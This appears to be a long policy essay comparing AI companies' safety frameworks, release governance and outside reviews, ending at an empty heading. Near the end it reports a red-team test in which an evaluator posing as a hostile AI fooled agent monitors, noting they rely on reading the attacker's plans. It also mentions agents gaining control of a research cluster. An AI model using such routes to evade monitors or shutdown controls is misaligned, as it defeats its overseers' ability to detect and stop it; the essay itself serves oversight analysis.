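Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Meta launched its Muse Spark model. This version made the risk thresholds easier to reach but loosened the restrictions on models that reach them. Previously, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being essential to causing it. Now a substantial contribution is usually enough. At the Critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue development if it judges catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels". At the High level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

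Loosening a rule the day before a launch is suspicious, but how suspicious depends largely on how close Muse Spark was to the old limits. According to an automated summary of *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta's post about the launch, Meta found no evidence of autonomous abilities that would pose a loss-of-control risk.

Meta's cyber tests are more specific than anything in Google's framework. A model first tries simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it succeeds 75% of the time in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it in that setting until it has completed harder tests. The rating can become final if, for example, the model completes an attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm. OpenAI's framework did not have a default like this in February.

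One of Meta's first checks for loss of control is whether a model can reliably finish programming tasks that take a professional two hours. GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours on a single attack, so a leading agent should easily pass this check and move on to the harder tests. One of these is for faster AI progress, judged partly by whether models master new benchmarks in several fields within six months of publication. Outsiders could check much of this, unlike Anthropic's calculation of its own pace. Other standards are lenient. One example allows a score of up to 50% on a test of agent misalignment, which presumably means a model could misbehave in half the cases and still pass. Meta calls these numbers illustrative.

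Meta also counts use by its own staff as deployment, so its rule at High can apply to internal agents, although not every requirement applies to every kind of deployment. It promises to publish a report explaining its risk rating with each major release, and to update the report if the model is involved in a major incident. Google's framework contains neither promise.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence behind Muse Spark's launch and compares the model with Meta's thresholds. But a reassuring result can go out of date quickly. At launch, Meta acknowledged that the model was relatively weak at long agent tasks and software engineering, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. Those weaknesses probably helped keep it away from the loss-of-control thresholds, and Meta set out to fix them in version 1.1. Weiss (2026) covered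 that update in July, three months after the launch, in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the delay also served as an example of a company policing itself. Meta's framework could have required a delay, for instance while the harder cyber tests were unfinished, but "safety and security" could equally refer to an ordinary software flaw. The delay is evidence of some caution, but without a related test result or threshold, we cannot conclude that the framework caused it.

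### xAI's broad promise

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June makes the broadest promise of the three. The company "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using any frontier model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Google requires no deployment safeguards for further training, and Meta restricts development only at the Critical risk level.

However, xAI does not publish a standard for "acceptable". It mentions risk tiers and thresholds without listing any. Its language also weakens when it describes what it would do. To keep risks acceptable, it "may" limit some features to trusted users, add controls or repeat its assessment. It "may" temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would unjustifiably increase a risk. It says it "will" report incidents to the authorities, but only where the law already requires it.

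In a February 2025 draft that covered only models not yet in development, xAI promised an update within three months (xAI, 2025). The version dated 20 August described "quantitative thresholds" that the company "may utilize" (xAI, 2025), and in December xAI still referred to quantitative thresholds (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version drops the phrase.

xAI is unusually frank about cyberattacks, writing that frontier models working as agents can already give "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and carrying out attacks. If OpenAI or Google said this about one of its own models, it would raise the question of whether the model had reached a threshold. xAI has not published such a threshold, so its statement has no specific consequence.

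Grok 4.7 tied with Argon and Astra for first place on CWE-bench, Engadget reports. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and Google cannot rule out that Argon is approaching the company's own critical level. But CWE-bench tests how well a model fixes security flaws, so the tie does not show that Grok can carry out cyberattacks as well as Astra. Grok also scored lower on a broader test of professional work, at 55% against Astra's 63%. The tie is still a good reason to ask how xAI rated Grok's ability to carry out attacks.

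A model card in xAI's earlier format would answer only part of that question. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and abilities that could help attackers, the same three categories as the current framework. A card like this gives a model's scores, but readers cannot compare them with tiers that xAI has not published.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index came out in July, so it may reflect xAI's previous framework.

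### What a framework constrains when nobody declares a threshold

A framework can affect a company's work even if the company never announces that a model has reached a threshold. It can require staff to run tests, require a named executive's approval for a launch, and give a worried employee a rule to cite. Google's monitoring of agents and Meta's two-stage testing may have resulted from their frameworks, though both companies also had other reasons to do this work.

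The frameworks constrain companies much less when a dangerous result is supposed to stop something. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model is below a threshold, above it with good safeguards, or still undecided by its developer. Google and xAI can stay silent without breaching their frameworks, because neither company has promised in its framework to announce every threshold that a model reaches. But that silence makes it impossible to tell whether the company owed the stricter safeguards.

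Declaring a threshold also exposes a company to complaints like The Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex. Nobody could make the same complaint about Grok, because xAI's framework does not tie particular safeguards to a published level. Meta's provisional High rating partly avoids this problem, because a test score triggers it before an executive has to make a judgement. However, Meta still runs and scores the test itself.

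With each release, developers could state whether the model has reached each threshold, has not reached it, or might have, and treat "might have" as reached. This would remove most of the ambiguity and would not require publishing dangerous details of the tests. For Argon, such a statement would have shown whether Google's security teams needed approval before using the model without its cyber guardrails.

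## Who inside a company can stop a release, and by what means

Declaring that a model has reached a threshold achieves little unless someone at the company can refuse to release it and has the technical means to enforce that refusal. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives ordinarily decide whether to release a model. The companies differ in who else can block a release and who can change the release rules.

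### Anthropic's two executives

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report, gather criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders, and send the report and the criticism to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic promises to share their decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "promptly" afterwards, so both bodies may learn of a decision only after it has been made.

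The officer has broad duties, including approving development and deployment decisions, making sure the policy has enough resources, and checking major contracts against it. But the officer is an employee, and so is in a weak position to overrule the chief executive. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the two disagree.

The board and the trust have a veto only when a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, in which case both must approve the Risk Report. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. Executives could avoid the vote by presenting a decision as based mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards and only secondarily on a comparison with rivals. The vote is also on a periodic report, so a model launched between reports might already be on sale when the board and the trust consider it.

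Otherwise, the trust's power comes from electing directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it can generally elect and remove a majority of them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three of them: the physicist Christopher Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

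Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But the only vote over a model that Anthropic's policy gives the trust is the one on marginal risk. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act, which would take too long to stop a launch planned for next week.

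The trust's directors also lacked a majority on the board in the weeks before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected one director. That left three directors on each side, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. He could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors if Daniela Amodei and the investors' director backed him. The trust could have prevented this by filling its empty seat, and the charter written for the listing may have changed the tie-breaking rule.

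The founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust could restrain management only while the founders or the employees supported it.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The group receives one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose different conditions. OpenAI wants these requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group makes the final decision only on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Leadership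 makes all other decisions and can do so without the group's involvement.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee seems to have gained a stronger power when OpenAI restructured that October. The terms that Delaware's attorney general announced let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. This power is broader than the veto held by Anthropic's trust because it does not depend on how executives justified the release.

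| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board chooses the chief executive; the policy does not say who chooses the officer | The full Risk Report and comments on it | Yes |
| Anthropic's board | The trust elects a majority; the founders control the vote for the rest | The same, after the decision | Yes, through its general authority; it must vote when marginal risk plays a major role |
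| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | The same, plus regular briefings | Only when marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's leadership | The board chooses the chief executive | The group's recommendation and reasons | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Drawn from the board | Whatever it asks for | Yes, under the 2025 terms |

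Anthropic has a stronger rule than OpenAI on amending its scaling policy. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them. OpenAI's framework does not require board approval for changes, so executives can rewrite the rules meant to constrain them unless a director objects.

### Disagreements that stay private

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode showed that a board's legal power can have little effect if employees side with management, although the dispute was not about blocking a particular model.

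The decisions of 2026 appear to have involved less conflict. The Safety Advisory Group sided with management on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, and OpenAI has not said that a safety body overruled management on that decision, the Astra release or the shelving of GPT-6.1.

This is only weak evidence that safety bodies never prevail. If advisers privately persuade an executive to wait, outsiders see an ordinary delay or nothing at all. Advisers who expect to lose may also not raise an objection. Sharma (2026) proposes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that companies record every override before the release, including who was responsible and why. OpenAI already documents the group's decisions and reasoning internally. It could publish how many recommendations leadership rejected each year without revealing anything dangerous about its models.

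### What each lever can stop

The bodies with the most authority, such as the board, take days or weeks to act. They can stop a training run or a launch, but the agent in the first section finishes a task in forty minutes, so they have to authorise other people in advance to stop a task.

| What the company stops | What it needs | Does this still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Monitoring during training; staff who may halt an expensive run without asking first | Yes for its own training, but others can train the published model further |
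| Internal use | A record of where copies are running; credentials it can revoke; isolation from other systems | Yes, but only on its own computers |
| General release | A decision before launch; to withdraw a model later, control of the servers that run it | No |
| One customer's access | Logs that link a person's accounts; identity checks | No |
| A single task | A live monitor; isolation; staff on call or an automatic block | No, except for copies the company hosts |

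Stopping a training run is the most drastic of these measures, but it leaves finished models in use. Ending internal use can be hard if an agent has already spread. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of a research cluster, and an agent with that much access might be able to interfere with the controls meant to stop it. The company therefore needs to keep its logs and shutdown controls where the agent can't reach them.

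Banning a customer works only if the customer can't return under another name. OpenAI suggests measuring this by having testers try to create many accounts without detection. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns investors that its checks on customers' identities vary by access channel. A ban may therefore work better for some customers than for others. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against about 30 targets, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Banning such a group can limit the damage, but usually after some harm has occurred.

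A monitor that can pause a task, such as Astra's, has the best chance of acting in time. A simpler method is to make the agent wait for human approval before certain actions. This works without an alarm or a quick response, but it slows the agent and depends on people reading what they approve.

### Once the weights are public

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The company cannot then withdraw it, ban a user or stop a task, because the model runs on other people's computers. Users can also remove the classifiers and train the model to refuse less. The company can still stop its own training and internal use.

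OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. Under it, a release of weights may call for a new assessment even if the company has already assessed the model, and testers should consider what attackers could achieve with further training. All the enforcement has to happen before the company publishes the weights, because it can't recall them if someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later. It could still restrict a model that it hosts.

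A precautionary designation is therefore much more useful before an open release than after it. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming emerges. Attackers might still find new uses later, but the developer would have evidence from real users before giving up control. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer doesn't choose the date and may not know it has happened.

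### Employees who object

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and other recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public. An update published in March 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

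These channels could get a warning past one obstructive manager, but a report does not pause a launch during the investigation. They also cover only breaches of the policy, which now commits the company to less than it did in 2025, so an employee worried about a poorly monitored agent may have no violation to report.

At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a violation of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it, so they don't need to prove that a rule was broken. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the company can withhold highly sensitive information. An employee who knows that the group advised against a launch can object much more effectively than one who only suspects it.

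Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop job candidates, current staff or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone who signs such a clause may disclose that it exists. The promise does not cover confidentiality, so a former employee could call a release reckless but might still be unable to publish the test results needed to support that claim.

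### Commercial pressure after the listing

Sharma suggests that a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which puts operating costs at about $17.5 billion. A full quarter without revenue would therefore use up only about 13% of the cash and investments. A delayed launch would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for the existing models.

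Anthropic can therefore afford a pause, but its long-term spending commitments make repeated pauses harder to afford. By the end of September it had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be almost $90 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. The actual payment schedule will differ, but the company needs to keep growing. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed.

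Lenders and partners may be able to put more pressure on a company than shareholders can. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Under such terms, a long pause could reduce Anthropic's revenue and, as a result, the funding that would help it get through the pause.

Public shareholders have little direct control and cannot elect a board that will release models faster on their own, because the founders and the trust hold most of the voting power. A falling share price would still matter to employees who own shares and to the company, which may want to raise more money. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay after the listing but had probably chosen it before, so the delay is weak evidence of how the company will decide after missing a quarterly forecast.

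### Pressure towards caution

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. The company warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, which makes a pause easier to defend to shareholders. But *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public, and Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap.

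Shareholders who want Anthropic to be more careful would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that they must hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. *Who controls powerful AI?*, an October Reuters story in The Standard, reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. If the shares that count were worth half of that, a group would need to hold $75 billion worth. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' entity can enforce the agreement separately, but an unhappy shareholder might want to challenge those same parties.

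Employees probably have more influence. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September and earned more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. Losing a few dozen senior researchers over a reckless launch could hurt it more than a delay would. But staff do not always favour restraint, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023, and many stand to gain from a higher share price. Customers are similarly divided, since they want both agents they can trust and the strongest model available. Sharma advises business customers to negotiate for notice when a developer materially changes its protections and, where possible, for a way out of the contract. Customers with those rights could make it expensive for a developer to weaken a safeguard.

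CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. This gives executives a financial reason to be careful, but a distant one, because a lawsuit requires an injury that someone can trace to a particular model, while a delay affects the next quarter's results. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning from the company that a serious incident involving any leading developer's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that hurt Anthropic's business. A careful company gets less benefit from its own restraint if a rival may cause the disaster anyway. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to prevail when the evidence of danger is uncertain, and to weaken after a visible accident, when customers and courts have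 something specific to hold against the company.

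## How outsiders can check whether a commitment was kept

Customers, employees and courts can hold a broken promise against a company only if they find out about it. Suppose the hypothetical company in the first section announces in September that its agent crossed the threshold in January and that its researchers did not use the agent until the new monitor was ready. An outsider would have four claims to check: the company judged the agent's abilities correctly, the monitor exists, the monitor works, and the researchers waited. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a visitor who watched the monitor block a forbidden command would still not know whether researchers had been using the agent since February.

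Some employees can see all the relevant evidence, so the table lists only outsiders.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Outsiders who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| The company judged the threshold correctly | Test scores, including those of unreleased models, and a chance to rerun the tests | Government testers, for some models; METR, which saw Anthropic's scores in autumn 2026 |
| The safeguard exists | Its settings and logs, and a list of the work it covers | Evaluators whom the company lets in |
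| The safeguard works | Determined attempts to get past it, and a record of what it missed | Anyone, for a public product; invited testers, for internal systems |
| The delay took place | A plan dated before the decision, and records of when training started or staff got access | Almost nobody, though METR learned when some of Anthropic's models became available to staff |

### Checks that need no permission

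Outsiders can test the safeguards on a public product without the company's help. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information, and testers then found that it would give detailed instructions for making the nerve agents Tabun and VX, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A test like this can prove that a safeguard fails, but a tester who finds no failure may not have tried hard enough. Outsiders also can't use these tests to check how a company monitors agents internally.

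Anyone can also compare versions of a policy, as *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* did in 2025 to show that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4. The company's main list of changes did not mention this, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. Comparing versions cannot reveal whether a company is ignoring a promise that remains in its policy.

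Several groups score companies on what they publish. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for explaining how it acquires training data, based on a passage in the company's own system card. Scores like this give companies a reason to disclose more. But the scorers mostly grade descriptions, so a company could score well by clearly describing a monitor that works badly.

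The longest of these descriptions is Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. It has a detailed appendix on internal monitoring, including of training runs and tests, and on classifiers that block actions during internal use. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. He made this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

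A description of a safeguard is not enough to show outsiders that a commitment was kept. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and then made its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourable. During those months, Anthropic could have truthfully told outsiders that the classifiers existed. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap, but outsiders could learn of it only after Anthropic did.

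### What METR found at Anthropic

Among outsiders, METR has come closest to checking a company's judgement about a threshold. On 5 November 2026 it published two papers on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines what the company wrote in August about the models it had on 15 July. The other estimates the speed-up as of October.

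Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August report and, over eleven weeks, a great deal of other data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It could therefore check Anthropic's reasoning but largely had to trust the scores.

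SiliconANGLE reported that in the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the factor of 2 that would meet its threshold, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which Brinsa quotes. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

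METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and thought "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In its August review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. For October, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose colleagues did the work, went further than the August review and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz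 notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the papers came out. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, because Anthropic saw the text before publication to redact it. But the company had already told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether METR changed Anthropic's mind or both reached the same view from the same data.

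### Eleven days short of the threshold

A factor of 1.97 means that Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it would once have made in 1.97 years. The threshold is two years' worth, which is about eleven more days of progress at the old pace, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely.

The factor is hard to check partly because it is a ratio, so an error in the old rate matters as much as an error in the new one. Suppose a company's score on some index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7. The factor is 1.97. If the old rate was really 9.8 points, the factor is 2.01, and the company is over the threshold without any change in its models. METR warned that the error could also go the other way, because Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later speedup look larger than it was.

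METR's own estimates for October vary much more than this.

| Basis of the estimate | Factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the range in the first row as a 95% confidence interval. If the errors follow a fairly typical distribution, an interval that wide implies very roughly a 35% to 60% chance that the true factor was above 2. This estimate leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include, because the interval covers only errors in each model's score.

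Whether an estimate includes internal models matters a great deal to anyone outside the company. According to Mowshowitz, an estimate in one of Anthropic's recent system cards was about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Even with a perfect analysis, that person could have been wrong about the threshold because they lacked the data from the internal models.

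Another question under the policy is whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. But it thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed named hiring as probably the biggest. Informal polls were less useful, because staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, and the company was obviously not improving its models 12 times as fast.

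With evidence like this, the outcome depends mostly on what the rule requires when the company is unsure. Under the precautionary rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, an estimate of 1.97 would have counted as crossing the threshold. The current policy treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that it is, so Anthropic could say in August that it had not been met, which was correct for its central estimate. A better rule would set the required probability in advance, for example by treating the threshold as met once the company thinks there is more than a 25% chance that it has been crossed. Reviewers could then use the evidence to challenge the company's probability estimate.

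### What the redactions kept from readers

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. The published version of METR's roughly 100-page report lacks most of the forecasts, the analysis of what might slow progress down, and a detailed description of the data METR saw. METR also could not publish some of its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. It could say where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

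Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could worsen the risks METR worries about.

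Competition is a good reason to hide training methods, but a poor one for making the public version of the August report more reassuring than the private one. The sentence "we may already have exceeded a factor of 2" is of almost no use to a rival, but it is the most important information in the report for a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR's review partly tests Mowshowitz's assumption that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. The company did not hide a disaster, but it did leave out some of its doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold.

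McCandlish is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he shares the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and he was defending the redactions that made the assessment harder to check. His reasons may be sincere, but this overlap is why redaction decisions need a reviewer too.

### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy has fairly strong protections for reviewers' independence when a full outside review is required. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the approval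 of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The reviewers see the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether these reasonably balance Anthropic's interests and society's. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to restrict what else they publish, including criticism of how it behaved during the review.

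Unless the trust asks for a review, one becomes mandatory only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold. In August it concluded the opposite, so this rule did not require anyone to check that conclusion. METR could question it because Anthropic had chosen to invite METR in. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could estimate that its model was just under the threshold and never trigger the review that would test that estimate.

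Reviewers also receive a report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic into changing course, but it cannot delay the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

In the yearly procedural review, the reviewer could check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, shared the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and gave the board quarterly updates on complaints from staff. The reviewer should find problems like the three-day delay in testing that Anthropic reported in 2024, but would not judge whether 1.97 was too close to 2, because the review does not cover substantive outcomes. In the clause that sets up the review, Anthropic does not commit to publishing the result.

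Some of the procedural deadlines also start only when Anthropic makes a judgement. If the company takes two months to determine that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, it still has 30 days after that to publish an analysis. If it publishes within those 30 days, a reviewer who compares the dates will find that it met the deadline. To detect the delay, the reviewer would need internal records of when staff first raised the question, which a narrow procedural review might not cover.

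### How earlier reviews worked

METR's earlier reviews show how much an outside check depends on the terms of the review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts. This simple arrangement lets a reviewer see exactly what will be withheld from the public.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had said about automated research in its first Risk Report, published that February. Anthropic had based its argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also faulted Anthropic for ignoring the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what happened later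 that year. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, including METR's own tests.

That review is partly encouraging, because METR publicly told Anthropic, a company it works with, that its evidence was inadequate, and then prepared a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had, so the public got a careful check of the argument for a model that was no longer the main concern.

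In October METR reviewed the part of the August report that deals with misaligned models, working only from the internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could redact anything and could veto publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews would have been published. The arrangement also gave the reviewers less freedom to publish than Anthropic's policy promises for a full outside review. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new ones for independent evaluators, and they expect later work to be different.

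The November papers drew on far more evidence than the October review and were much more heavily redacted, probably because the extra evidence contained more secrets. A reviewer who sees forecasts and training records can reach a much better conclusion than one who sees only a finished report, but has to ask the public to trust that conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

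In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting in embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access close to an employee's. According to Amodei, the company had begun working with them by late November. McCandlish said that METR's assessment had started well before this arrangement and was separate from it, so the November papers are not evidence of how the arrangement performs.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, playing a hostile AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitoring, because they would have to do their planning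 where monitors could read it.

Readers of a Risk Report could not have learned this from the report. The monitoring existed, and a description of it might have sounded convincing, but someone had to attack it to find out that it depended on reading the attacker's plans. If later models can plan an attack without writing much down, the reassuring part of the finding will no longer hold, and somebody will have to repeat the test.

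Embedded evaluators could also check delays, which outsiders have found almost impossible to do. To check Anthropic's postponement of pretraining to January, an evaluator could look at the original schedule in October and confirm in December that the run had not begun. To check the new 14-day wait before a model helps improve its successors, the evaluator could compare the date training ended with the date researchers gained access.

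This kind of check matters because much happens before a launch. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR's papers call Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline using the dates when they became available to most Anthropic staff. Publishing such dates after a few months would let anyone see whether the company had observed the wait, and would reveal little about how it trains its models.

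Access alone does not make an evaluator useful to the public. An embedded evaluator who finds a problem and can tell only the chief executive is in much the same position as a worried employee. The public will know the arrangement works when an evaluator publishes something the company would have preferred to keep quiet and is allowed to stay on.

### Testing by governments

Government institutes don't need a company's money or approval to survive, which may have made it easier for the UK institute to publish its unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra. The institute's work can also improve a product before release, and Transformer credits it with making ChatGPT agent safer.

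These tests give good evidence of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, but much weaker evidence of whether a company kept its promise. A tester with early access does not see whether the safety committee objected, whether staff were already using the model without a monitor, or whether the company had planned to launch in August and waited until September. The institute also has to work with the version and the time that the developer provides. It published its findings on Astra 25 days after the release began, though OpenAI had the institute's early results by then.

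### Payment and the right to publish

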